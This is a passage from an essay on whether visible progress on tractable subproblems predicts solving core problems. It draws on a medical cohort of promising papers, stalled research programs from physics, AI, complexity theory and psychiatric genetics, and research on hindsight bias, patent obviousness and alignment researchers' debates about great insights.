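Money or commercial interest may also have mattered. Papers with an author from industry were about ten times as likely to lead to experiments in humans, and papers with industry support were about three times as likely. Companies may have picked the better ideas, or they may have paid for trials that other ideas never got. We can't tell which from this cohort. If the second explanation is right, some of the 74 technologies that never reached a trial failed because they had no sponsor, and we can learn little about the science from their failure.

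Some of the 74 may also have needed more time. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* (Weber, 2013) cites follow-up work in which the median time from a basic discovery to the first highly cited human study was 24 years. The papers in the cohort had 20 to 24 years. That median covers only discoveries that led to such a study, so it can't show how many of the remaining promises would eventually have been fulfilled. But it suggests that the 5% is better treated as the rate after about two decades than as the final one. The sample is also small. Even if the 101 papers were a random sample, five successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

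### Good results in animals, and chains of citations

Scientists had tested 1,026 treatments for acute stroke in animals, commonly measuring how much each one reduced the infarct, the area of tissue that dies when its blood supply stops. The core problem is helping human patients, and shrinking an infarct in an animal is a tractable subproblem because researchers can measure progress on it within a single experiment.

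Ioannidis reports that the stroke treatments that went on to human testing had shrunk infarcts in animals by about as much as those that did not. He infers that the selection did not follow rational principles. That may be too harsh, because developers could have had sensible reasons other than infarct size, such as safety or ease of dosing. The comparison also doesn't show whether treatments that did better in animals would have done better in people. Still, tracing a stroke drug backward could mislead a historian, who would find an encouraging animal result at the start of the drug's history and might take it for the reason the drug advanced, even though the abandoned treatments had done about as well.

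Weber made a newer and much larger forward count, using about 20 million articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. He traced each article to the articles that cited it, then to the ones that cited those, and so on, checking whether the chain ever reached an article purely about humans. It did for 20% of articles about animals, 38% of articles about cells and molecules, and 39% of articles about both. These rates are far higher than 5%, mainly because this test is much easier to meet. An article can count as a success because a study of patients cites a paper that mentions it in passing, even if no patient benefits. The database holds only part of the citation record, so the true shares are probably higher.

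Weber also found that 54% of all citations stayed within the same category of research, 36% went to a neighboring category and only 10% went to the opposite side of his map. Basic findings that reached human studies generally went through intermediate work first. This pattern is weak support for the argument from past successes that starting small works, because researchers in stalled programs also cite nearby work. Small steps would therefore dominate the record even in a field where they seldom led to a treatment.

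### What the cohort leaves open

Of these studies, the one of 101 papers comes closest to testing whether visible early progress usually leads to the goal. In this sample it usually didn't, at least within two decades. The 5% shouldn't be read as the success rate of tractable subproblems in general, because the investigators chose papers for the promises in them, and a promise in a journal article may reflect what its authors thought editors and funders wanted to read. The investigators also didn't check whether each finding was an easy piece of a harder problem that people had already stated.

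The cohort also consists of papers rather than research programs, and a program may need dozens of papers to produce one treatment. If each paper in a successful program made its own promise, most of those promises might look unfulfilled even though the program reached its goal. But all 101 papers appeared in leading journals, so the cohort leaves out research that never got that far and probably overstates how often promising ideas in general reach patients.

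Medicine also has hurdles that mathematics and physics lack. A treatment can work and still fail because it is too expensive, causes side effects, or arrives after a better one, so solving the scientific problem is only part of what counts as success in the cohort.

Most importantly, the cohort has no comparison group for the 5%. The investigators did not follow matching papers that made no promises, or attempts to develop a treatment directly without the laboratory work, so the cohort can't show which route was more likely to succeed.

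## Research programs that had traction and then stalled

The medical cohort shows how rarely early promise led to a treatment, but it shows little of how a stalled program looked to the people working on it. Four programs from physics, AI, complexity theory and psychiatric genetics show this better. Able people worked on each for years and got results, but each program lost momentum before it reached its core problem.

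These four programs are a biased selection, chosen because they stalled. They show that programs with traction can stall, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

### Vortex atoms

By the 1860s chemists could do a great deal with atoms without knowing what an atom was. In *On Vortex Atoms* (1867), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, set out that a theory of the atom would have to explain why all atoms of an element seemed identical and permanent, and why each element gave off light at its own set of frequencies. The usual picture of atoms as tiny, perfectly hard lumps assumed their permanence without explaining it, and Thomson called this picture a "monstrous assumption".

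Thomson thought he had found a better theory of atoms in fluid mechanics. In 1858 Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that nothing can create or destroy a vortex in a perfect, or frictionless, fluid. A smoke ring, which is a spinning tube of air bent into a circle, is a rough example. Friction soon stops a smoke ring, but in a perfect fluid the ring would spin forever, and a knotted tube would stay knotted. Thomson proposed that atoms were vortices in the ether, the fluid that physicists then believed filled all space. Different elements would be different knots and links, and an atom would give off light as its vortex vibrated.

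Nobody could observe an atom, but mathematicians could study ideal vortices and classify knots, so those became the subproblems. Progress was quick. Thomson proved a theorem about circulation in fluids in 1869 and worked out the vibrations of a straight vortex in 1880. Peter Guthrie Tait began tabulating knots, and by 1885 he and two collaborators had classified most of those with up to ten crossings. J. J. Thomson, who later discovered the electron, won a Cambridge prize for a mathematical study of vortex rings and used the study to sketch a theory of how atoms combine. James Clerk Maxwell, the leading theorist of the day, wrote in 1875 that the difficulties were enormous but that "the glory of surmounting them would be unique".

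The most serious problem for the vortex theory of the atom was stability. Helmholtz's theorem guarantees that a vortex ring survives, but not that it keeps its shape after a collision, and atoms in a gas collide constantly. Kelvin tried for about twenty years to prove that the ring was stable and came to believe that it wasn't. No one managed to derive gravity or the spectrum of a single element from the theory either. No experiment refuted vortex atoms, but physicists gradually stopped working on them, and after 1897 they could use the electron in their models of the atom.

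Much of the work on vortex atoms survived. Students of fluid dynamics still learn Kelvin's circulation theorem, and knot theory began with Tait's tables. Mathematicians didn't prove some of Tait's conjectures until the 1980s and 1990s, and biologists now use knot theory to study the enzymes that untangle DNA. Someone who traced knot theory back to vortex atoms might well count the program as a success. But Kelvin was trying to find out what atoms are, and physicists answered that question with quantum mechanics, without using his knots.

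### Blocks-world AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Minsky and Seymour Papert proposed to start with "micro-worlds", domains so simple that a program could represent everything about them. Physicists had set a respectable precedent by learning a great deal from frictionless planes. The favorite micro-world was a table with colored blocks, pyramids and a box.

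The most famous blocks-world program was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970. A user could type an order in ordinary English to pick up a big red block, and SHRDLU would identify the block, clear away anything on top of it, and move a simulated arm. The program could usually work out what "it" referred to, and it could explain a move by giving the goal the move served. Other programs learned what an arch was from examples, or identified the solid objects in a line drawing. In 1970 an MIT robot viewed a small structure of blocks through a camera and built a copy.

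The British government's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to assess AI research, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill found that AI had fallen far short of its promises. He put much of the blame on the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search as its world gets bigger. He was impressed by SHRDLU, but thought it worked because there was so little to talk about in its world. British support for AI then shrank to a handful of universities. AI researchers already knew about the combinatorial explosion and had been looking for ways around it for over a decade, but they hadn't found one that let a program move from a simple world like SHRDLU's to the real one.

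The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a deeper objection, that everyday understanding does not divide into parts that can be studied separately. A physicist can study a frictionless plane and add friction later because the simple case is part of the complicated one. In his view, everyday understanding is different. Following a story about a birthday party requires knowing about presents, money, friendship and disappointment, and each of those is connected to everything else. If he was right, researchers could not produce everyday understanding by combining micro-worlds, however many they finished.

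Dreyfus called the underlying mistake the *first-step fallacy*, an idea he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is treating an early success as the first step toward the goal when nobody has shown that it leads there. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

The monkey joke is a good reply to anyone who offers early success as proof. It's a poor reason to expect failure, because people who reached their goals also took a first step, and a critic could have told them the same joke. The charge carried weight in this case because of Dreyfus's separate argument that everyday understanding doesn't divide into parts. Winograd came to accept much of that argument. He found SHRDLU very hard to extend, and by 1986 he had co-written a book criticizing the approach behind it.

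David Waltz got the line-drawing program to work by letting each junction in a drawing rule out interpretations of its neighbors. This technique, constraint propagation, now helps solve scheduling problems. Researchers also still use block stacking to test planning programs. On the core problem, today's language models can discuss almost anything in ordinary English, but they learned to do so from enormous amounts of text, with little help from micro-worlds. The micro-worlds approach stalled for good, although the field of AI has since achieved much of what Minsky wanted.

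### Restricted circuits and P versus NP

The third core problem, P versus NP, has an exact statement. Stephen Cook posed it in 1971, and it asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. "Quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Given a list of 300 names, a computer can quickly check the 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying all the possible groups. Most theorists think the answer to P versus NP is no, written P ≠ NP. To prove it, they would have to show that every possible quick algorithm fails on some problem whose solutions are quick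 to check.

Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, looked like a way to start on P versus NP. Any quick algorithm can be turned into a family of small circuits, one for each input size. So if finding groups of mutual friends needs circuits that outgrow every fixed power of the input size, then P ≠ NP. Proving this for all circuits was too hard, so theorists studied weaker ones. Some theorists banned NOT gates, which gives *monotone* circuits, and others limited the number of layers of gates.

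In 1985 Alexander Razborov proved that monotone circuits for the clique problem must grow faster than any polynomial in the input size. Others soon strengthened his bound to exponential, and around the same time theorists proved exponential bounds for circuits with few layers. These results followed a decade of little progress, and they naturally raised hopes that researchers could remove the remaining restrictions one at a time.

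There was already reason for doubt in 1985, when Razborov proved that monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates, must also be very large to pair people off so that everybody gets a compatible partner. Pairing has a quick algorithm, so banning NOT gates had made an easy problem hard. The bound for the friends problem might therefore be due as much to the ban as to the difficulty of the problem itself.

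Razborov and Steven Rudich explained in 1994 why it was so difficult to go further. Any yes-or-no function has a table listing its output for every input. The known proofs generally worked by finding a property that the hard function's table has and that the table of any function with a small circuit lacks. They noticed that most tables filled in at random usually have the property too, and that a computer can usually check for it in a time that is reasonable given the size of the table. They called a proof that uses a property with both of these features a *natural proof*.

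If somebody found a natural proof that worked against all small circuits, the property it relied on would be a test for randomness, because a random table would usually have it and a table that came from a small circuit never would. But cryptographers build small circuits whose output is supposed to look random to anyone without the secret key. The test would distinguish the output of every such circuit from random data. So if strong cryptography of this kind is possible, as most experts think it is, no natural proof can show that a problem needs large unrestricted circuits. Good cryptography requires some problems to be hard, and that hardness prevents natural proofs from showing that they are hard.

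Razborov and Rudich showed that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to lack at least one of the features that the successful proofs had shared, not that P ≠ NP was unprovable. A 1975 result had already ruled out proofs that rely only on *diagonalization*, which builds an object that differs from every item on a list. The restricted-circuit work remained useful in other areas. For example, theorists used the bounds for shallow circuits to build generators whose output those circuits can't distinguish from random numbers.

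A history written in early 2026 could have stopped there. Then on November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof, found by AI, of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson describes it in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) as something theorists had regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. It concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. Such circuits can compute the determinant of a table of numbers at modest size. The permanent has the same formula with every minus sign changed to a plus, and the proofs show that its circuits have to outgrow every fixed power of n, the number of rows. Anthropic's bound is

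2^(c · (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0.

With logarithms to base 2, n^k equals 2^(k · log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k · log n for any fixed k.

Both proofs end with a diagonalization, which according to Aaronson should let them avoid the natural-proofs barrier. They don't settle P versus NP because, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones. A randomized algorithm can quickly check whether an algebraic circuit of this kind computes anything other than zero. The matching question for Boolean circuits, whether any input makes the output true, is as hard as the friends problem even for circuits with only two layers.

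Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni founded geometric complexity theory, a program that planned to use advanced geometry to work toward P versus NP, starting with the permanent and determinant. The AI proofs solved that first problem with essentially no algebraic geometry. People had hoped that solving it would produce tools for P versus NP, but the AI solution did not. Computational Complexity leaves the program's future open.

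A day later OpenAI posted a proof that settles how fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed another result inside it. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that the proof includes the first bound for unrestricted Boolean circuits on a problem of this kind that grows faster than the input. The problem is to decide whether all the items in a list are different. OpenAI's computer-checked proof covered another type of network, but *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) translated the result to ordinary circuits and checked the translation by computer. The bound grows like n · (log n)^η, where n is the number of input bits and η is a positive number that nobody has worked out.

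This is a real advance on unrestricted circuits after half a century, but it is tiny compared with what P ≠ NP requires. Even a bound of n², which would be far larger, wouldn't be enough. P versus NP was still open on December 3, when Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that there were no good approaches to it. The program of restricted circuits could fairly be called stalled from the mid-1990s until November 2026, but it is much less clear what to call it now.

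### Candidate genes for depression

Depression runs in families, and twin studies suggest that genes account for somewhat more than a third of the differences in people's risk. In the 1990s psychiatrists wanted to know which genes were involved and how they combined with stressful events. They could not yet read whole genomes, so they picked a gene that seemed biologically plausible and compared people with different versions of it. The favorite was the gene for the serotonin transporter, the protein that drugs such as Prozac act on.

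Avshalom Caspi and colleagues published the best-known result in *Science* in 2003, using data on 847 New Zealanders followed since early childhood. Among people who had been through several stressful events in five years, 43% of those with two short copies of the serotonin transporter gene had become depressed, compared with 17% of those with two long copies. The journal listed work on genes for mental illness among the runners-up for its breakthrough of the year, and hundreds of similar studies followed.

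The striking percentages came from a small part of the sample. About one in seven participants had experienced four or more stressful events, and about one in six carried two short copies, so the highest-risk group would have had around 20 people.

In 2019, Richard Border and colleagues tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often in connection with depression, each in at least ten publications, using samples of between 62,000 and 443,000 people. They found no clear evidence that any of the variants researchers had focused on in these genes affected depression, either directly or in combination with stress. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes.

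Border and colleagues tried several definitions of depression and stress, and calculated that even quite poor measurement couldn't have hidden effects as large as the ones in the literature. This addresses a possible objection from defenders of the earlier work, that very large studies measure depression and stress crudely while a small study can use long interviews.

The program stalled because genetic effects on depression are very small. Suppose 15% of people without a variant become depressed, and the variant raises the odds by 5%, which is typical of the variants that have since held up. The rate among carriers is then about 15.6%. A study needs roughly 50,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. Most candidate-gene studies had a few hundred people in total. At that size nearly every significant result would be a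 fluke, and publication filters kept null results out of journals. Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reported in 2011 that 96% of first reports of a gene interacting with the environment in psychiatry were significant, but only 27% of attempts to replicate such findings were.

Most of the apparent progress on candidate genes wasn't real, whereas Tait's knots are real knots, SHRDLU did move its blocks, and Razborov's theorem is true. At the time, the candidate gene work looked just as solid, with significant results in good journals. Perhaps it shouldn't count as a stalled program in the strict sense, which requires progress on the subproblem, but anyone listing promising programs in 2005 would have included it.

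Less survived from this program than from the others. Researchers kept the cohorts and DNA samples, and they remained suspicious of small genetic studies. They switched to searching the whole genome in very large samples, and by 2025 an international consortium had linked nearly 700 variants to depression. Each variant has a small effect, and psychiatrists still can't fully explain how they lead to the illness.

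### Neural networks

In 1958, Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple machine that learned to sort patterns. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy, which was paying for it, expected an eventual machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". By the mid-1960s, some perceptrons could recognize simple shapes and letters.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron with one trainable layer couldn't determine whether a figure was connected if each of its units received input from only a limited part of the image. Networks with more layers might do better, but nobody had a good way to train them, and Minsky and Papert's intuition was that this extension would be "sterile". Funding largely disappeared, and Rosenblatt, who had invented the perceptron, died in 1971.

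A careful historian would have classified neural networks as a stalled program in 1975 but would classify them as a success in 2026, because they can now interpret images and generate speech and text. In the 1980s, researchers learned to train networks with several layers using a method called backpropagation. They lost interest again around the turn of the century, then returned for good after a large network won an image-recognition contest in 2012. The table shows roughly how a fair-minded survey might have classified each program at four dates.

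| Program | 1975 | 1990 | 2005 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vortex atoms | Stalled | Stalled | Stalled | Stalled |
| Blocks-world AI | In doubt | Stalled | Stalled | Stalled |
| Restricted circuits | Not yet under way | Promising | Stalled | In doubt |
| Candidate genes for depression | Not yet under way | Barely under way | Promising | Stalled |
| Neural networks | Stalled | Promising | Out of favor | Success |

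A claim that a research program stalled therefore needs a date. It is still true that neural networks had stalled by 1975, but it would have been wrong to conclude from the same evidence that they had failed. Unless people choose the date in advance, both critics and defenders of small steps can cite neural networks, critics by judging them in 1975 and defenders by judging them in 2026.

Giving every program the same number of years doesn't remove the difficulty. The perceptron was 17 years old in 1975. Vortex atom theory was 17 in 1884, a year after J. J. Thomson published his prize essay, and was doing rather well. Anyone judging each program at 17 years would have ranked vortex atoms above neural networks. A longer wait would have reversed the ranking, but few funders can wait half a century.

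The revival of neural networks came partly from inside the program. The basic idea of backpropagation was already in Paul Werbos's 1974 doctoral thesis, which hardly anyone in the field read. But the networks that won in 2012 also needed fast graphics chips, developed for video games, and more than a million labeled photographs from the internet. Nobody in 1975 could have found either by studying the perceptron more closely.

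### Could anyone have told at the time?

The failure of candidate-gene research was mostly foreseeable at the time. By the early 2000s, statisticians and geneticists were warning that small studies of this kind seldom replicated, and the methods for calculating sample size were already in textbooks. They didn't know how small the true effects were. They could have learned this from a single study of the right size, but nobody collected that many people until the 2010s.

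The other programs also had critics who turned out to be right. Maxwell saw that the difficulties with vortex atoms were enormous, and Dreyfus and Lighthill doubted micro-worlds while SHRDLU was still famous. Trusting critics because of these cases would repeat the survivorship bias, this time with warnings, because it ignores the critics who were wrong. Minsky and Papert, for example, had better mathematics than Dreyfus, but their intuition about networks with more layers was wrong. A fair test of critics would have to include every program that somebody once called hopeless.

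One could instead examine the assumption that connected each subproblem to its core problem. Kelvin needed vortex rings to be stable, Minsky needed micro-worlds to combine, the circuit theorists needed their methods to work without the restrictions, and the geneticists needed effects large enough for their samples to detect. People could have stated each assumption at the outset, and some did. But neural networks also depended on an unproven assumption, that somebody would find a practical way to train many layers. A funder who dropped every program with an unproven assumption in 1970 would have dropped neural networks, the one program that later worked.

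Some of these assumptions were easier to test than others. A bigger sample would have tested the geneticists' assumption directly, and Razborov's result on pairing had already tested the theorists' assumption and given some reason to doubt it. Kelvin's was harder to test because checking stability was itself the hard part. So asking for an early test of the link seems more useful than asking whether the link exists, though it would have helped with perhaps two of these four programs.

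Visible progress would have been a poor guide to eventual success, as it was for the stroke treatments that did well in animals. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes a public attempt to settle P versus NP with a swarm of AI agents. After about twenty hours, its website showed 117 agents at work and 457 small results that a proof checker had accepted. Maier argues that none of this shows that P versus NP is any closer to being settled. Tait's table of knots grew in the same way, with every entry correct.

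Bill Gasarch, a complexity theorist and Fortnow's co-blogger, reviews his predictions about when the Unique Games Conjecture would be proved in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was wrong. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he was thinking it would take another 10 to 20 years, but it took seven months. He was also surprised by a result on the speed of matrix multiplication. In October 2026 he wondered whether OpenAI's latest method might be the best possible, but he writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. The proof came within about a month.

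Experts can also be wrong about whether a conjecture is true. Many theorists had built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that one central problem in NP requires fully exponential time to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an OpenAI proof in October that the hypothesis is false. Anyone trying to prove the hypothesis would never have succeeded, however good their subproblems were.

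P versus NP is still unsolved, so nobody can yet tell which forecasts about it are right. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that he won't see a proof in his lifetime, by man or machine, because too much has to happen first. A reader replied that someone a few centuries ago could have said the same of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, since a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement, yet mathematicians eventually proved it. According to Faisal, Zamir raised a chance he had put at 1% to perhaps 5% after the new circuit bound, though he offered the figures only as an illustration. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, feels for the first time that a proof "is not far". Fortnow and Aaronson, who have both studied the problem for decades, wrote these posts eight days apart.

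## How knowing the outcome changes the judgment of earlier work

When somebody settles P versus NP, one of those two forecasts will probably look wise and the other naive, and people will find it hard to remember how open the question seemed in 2026. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this difficulty in 1975, in the experiments that began research on hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003) reprints the original paper.

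### One war with four endings

Students in Israel each read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and knew the mountains. The British suffered from the heat and cold, and their officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. Other passages described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy.

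Fischhoff listed four possible outcomes for each event and randomly divided the students into five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four read the same passage plus a sentence reporting one of the outcomes as the true one, so three of those groups received a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been in light of the passage. These are the averages for the war from one sample of 100 students:

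| Outcome | Students who heard no ending | Students who heard that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (what really happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The first column adds up to about 100%, as it should, but the second adds up to 171% because each group assigned a higher probability to the ending it had heard.

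Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with different events and students, which gave him 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students gave the reported outcome a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it. Only about 2% of students treated the reported outcome as inevitable by giving it a probability of 100%.

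Hearing the ending also changed which facts students considered important. They rated each fact's relevance to the outcome on a seven-point scale. In one sample, the fact that the officers had learned caution after setbacks received an average rating of 5.78 from students who heard that the British had won, 4.11 from those who heard that the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 from those who heard no ending. A historian may similarly see a research program's early setbacks as valuable lessons because the program later succeeded.

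Raising the probability can be reasonable because, as Fischhoff points out, someone who hears of a Gurkha victory might learn something true about colonial wars. So in a second experiment he gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. They still gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who hadn't known it. In a third experiment, students guessed what other students, who knew no ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for that outcome than those who did not. This third task is the closest to a historian's because it requires judging what other people could have foreseen.

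Learning an outcome can also distort people's memory of what they predicted. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, then asked them weeks or months later to recall their predictions. People who believed an event had occurred remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. Scientists interviewed about what they expected from their early work could easily make the same error.

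Fischhoff compares reasoning from a known outcome to solving a maze backwards, which can hide the wrong turns one might have taken from the entrance. Students who knew the outcome also gave more reasons for their answers. A detailed explanation of why a subproblem led to a solution is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have predicted that it would.

Paul Slovic and Fischhoff extended the work to research results in 1977. In one of their examples, researchers would inject a virgin rat with blood from a rat that had just given birth, and watch whether it behaved like a mother toward the newborns. Some participants considered both possible results in advance and estimated, for each, how likely further rats were to behave the same way. Others learned the first result and then made the same estimate. Those who knew the result were more confident that it would be repeated, though the gap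 narrowed when they had to explain how the opposite result might have happened. This error concerns what an early result implies about later ones, so it is different from misjudging the past.

### How well the findings replicate

Chen and colleagues repeated both studies in 2021 and found hindsight bias each time. Seda and colleagues later repeated Fischhoff's second experiment in Brazil and found no significant difference between people who knew an outcome and people who didn't. The effect sizes come from two FORRT entries in an online atlas of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* and *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, and from Seda and colleagues (2025).

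In the table, *d* is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Assuming answers follow a bell curve, the last column converts *d* into the chance that a random person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than a random person who didn't. If knowing the outcome had no effect, that chance would be 50%.

| Replication | Original study | Participants | *d* | Chance of a higher answer |
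|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Fischhoff 1975, second experiment | 890 | 0.60 | 66% |
| Chen and colleagues | Slovic and Fischhoff 1977, first experiment | 608 | 0.40 | 61% |
| Seda and colleagues | Fischhoff 1975, second experiment | 431 | 0.12 | 53% |

The figure of 0.12 comes from an exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons. FORRT also lists a second failure, by Pinto in 2024. It may share data with the study by Seda and colleagues, since Pinto also looked at depressive symptoms and reported the null result in almost the same words.

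The Brazilian sample was probably large enough to detect an effect the size of Chen's. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants evenly among five groups, each comparison had about 86 people on either side. That would give about a 97% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.60, but only about a 12% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.12. So the effect in Brazil was probably smaller, and it isn't clear why. Fischhoff's second experiment had given a weak result for the Gurkha war. Students who tried to ignore a report of British victory put the probability of that victory at 29.8%, compared with 29.4% among students who had never heard the report. Fischhoff attributed this weak result to chance, but the effect may depend a good deal on the passage and the readers.

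In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reports that later studies found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings. Warning people about it has no discernible effect, while helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it. Fischhoff founded the field and summarizes studies he especially likes, so his review is not a systematic count of successes and failures. Even so, fifty years of varied research make it very unlikely that the bias is an artifact of a few vignettes from 1975. Knowing an outcome often makes it seem more predictable than it was, but the average shift of 10.8 points is much less secure, and historians shouldn't use it as a numerical correction.

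Even taken at face value, the 1975 effect is modest compared with the effect that forgetting failures can have. Suppose a well-informed person at the time would have given a subproblem a 10% chance of leading to the core problem. Doubling the odds raises that to 18%, and multiplying them by 3.5, the largest shift in Fischhoff's first experiment, raises it to 28%. In the earlier hypothetical example, forgetting failures made a true success rate of 10% look like 67%. But Fischhoff's students only read a short passage with one sentence added, whereas someone judging a real discovery usually learns about it from papers and textbooks written by people who also knew the outcome.

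### Patent examiners

US patent examiners must decide whether an invention would already have been obvious to people skilled in its field, because an obvious invention can't be patented. Karshtedt's *Nonobviousness* (2021) explains that they must judge this as of the filing date, even if they evaluate the application much later. They may combine several earlier documents to show that the invention was obvious, but *Combating Hindsight Reconstruction in Patent Prosecution* explains that they may not rely on knowledge that came only from the inventor. Hindsight can lead them to rely on it without noticing, and to call an invention obvious because they have already read how it works.

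Tan (2023), in *The Road Not Taken*, argues that hindsight bias should be worse in unfamiliar areas of technology, where an inventor faces many possible paths and has little existing knowledge to help choose among them. Once one path has worked, a patent examiner may find it hard to see why anyone would have preferred another. The inventions that were hardest to foresee would then be especially likely to seem obvious afterward.

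Tan found support for this in accepted and rejected patent applications. The data include hand-collected arguments that applicants made against rejections for obviousness, and the cases in which examiners then changed their minds. A reversal suggests that the first judgment was wrong, but a persistent applicant or a good lawyer might win one even if the rejection was right. Examiners may also make more errors on unfamiliar technology simply because they know less about it. And according to *Combating Hindsight Reconstruction in Patent Prosecution*, they are under pressure to reject claims on first examination, whatever the claims contain. That pressure would produce many mistaken rejections even without hindsight bias, although it wouldn't by itself explain why unfamiliar technology fared worse.

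Unlike the vignettes, Tan's study examines professionals making decisions with real consequences. If Tan is right, hindsight will distort the history of a young field more than that of a mature one. Alignment research today, like early deep learning, has few established results to guide a choice between approaches.

Patent law once had a stricter safeguard. An examiner could reject a combination of known ideas as obvious only by identifying some teaching, suggestion or motivation that would have led a skilled person to combine them. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that this could not be the only test, partly because it had become too rigid. Historians could still use a similar test. Before calling a subproblem a natural route to the core problem, they could look for someone who gave a reason to think so before the route had worked.

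### Questions, definitions and sources

Knowing the outcome can affect a historian's work before they judge anything. Møller argues in *Reading History Forward* (2020) that this knowledge affects which questions scholars ask, how they define their subject, and which sources they use. He illustrates this with research on medieval parliaments, including some of his own.

Rulers summoned the first assemblies when it suited them, as a way of exercising power. Popes began using legal representatives at assemblies around 1200, kings soon copied them, and nobles, clergy and townspeople only later turned these assemblies into a check on the crown. Social scientists knew that parliaments had eventually limited the power of kings, so they defined parliaments as institutions that constrain rulers and asked what had forced rulers to accept limits. Starting there made it hard to see how the assemblies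 had begun. Many also relied on numerical data that covered large areas at intervals of 50 or 100 years, which could hardly show why a particular pope had called a meeting.

Examining an earlier period directly can change conclusions drawn from later data. Studies of post-1960 data had found higher union membership in countries with the Ghent system, in which unions run unemployment insurance. Scholars inferred that left-wing parties had created such systems before the Second World War. Møller cites Rasmussen and Pontusson, who collected data back to 1900 and found that the system had not originally raised membership. The effect came from growing state subsidies after 1945. They also argued that Social Liberal parties had favored the system, while Social Democrats had usually preferred state-run insurance.

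Writers can make the same errors with the history of ChatGPT. The researchers who introduced the attention mechanism and the transformer were mainly trying to improve machine translation. A writer who asks which steps led to ChatGPT will probably include both and describe them as advances in language modeling, which can change what people think the original problem was. A writer who finds sources by following citations back from GPT-3 will also miss most of the other approaches that looked reasonable in 2014.

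Møller recommends reading widely in the historical literature before looking for support for any hypothesis, and then testing the resulting ideas against new evidence. He acknowledges that historians have their own assumptions and sometimes also interpret earlier events in light of what came later. His approach also depends on a good historical literature. One exists for medieval parliaments, but much of the recent history of AI comes from participants who know how it turned out and may have a reputation to protect.

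### Did great insights look compelling at the time?

Alignment researchers have debated this problem using the cases of Darwin and Einstein. *Intuitions about solving hard problems* (Ngo, 2022) proposed that anyone who makes an important breakthrough should be able to explain its key insight in an intuitively compelling way. Listeners needn't believe the idea, but they should readily see that it would be a big insight if true. Ngo's best examples were Einstein's insights that time is relative and that gravity is equivalent to acceleration. Ngo also listed Darwin, Newton and others.

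Ngo then considered several ideas behind existing alignment proposals and thought none was powerful enough to solve the hard version of the problem. He wanted researchers to say explicitly which part of a proposal is meant to solve that version, or to admit that the proposal is meant only for the case where alignment turns out to be fairly easy. His history therefore supports something close to the streetlight critique.

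Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, replied that the test was too strict. He predicted that most great solutions, traced back far enough, would include a crucial step that didn't look like the right kind of idea. He said people often built on rough or incorrect models and later threw them away. Shimi also saw a double standard in the examples. Ngo had named Turing machines as a possible exception, because someone hearing Alan Turing's construction might reasonably have wondered whether it was just a complicated mess. Shimi said Ngo was imagining Turing before the important theorems, but Darwin and Einstein after their theories had matured.

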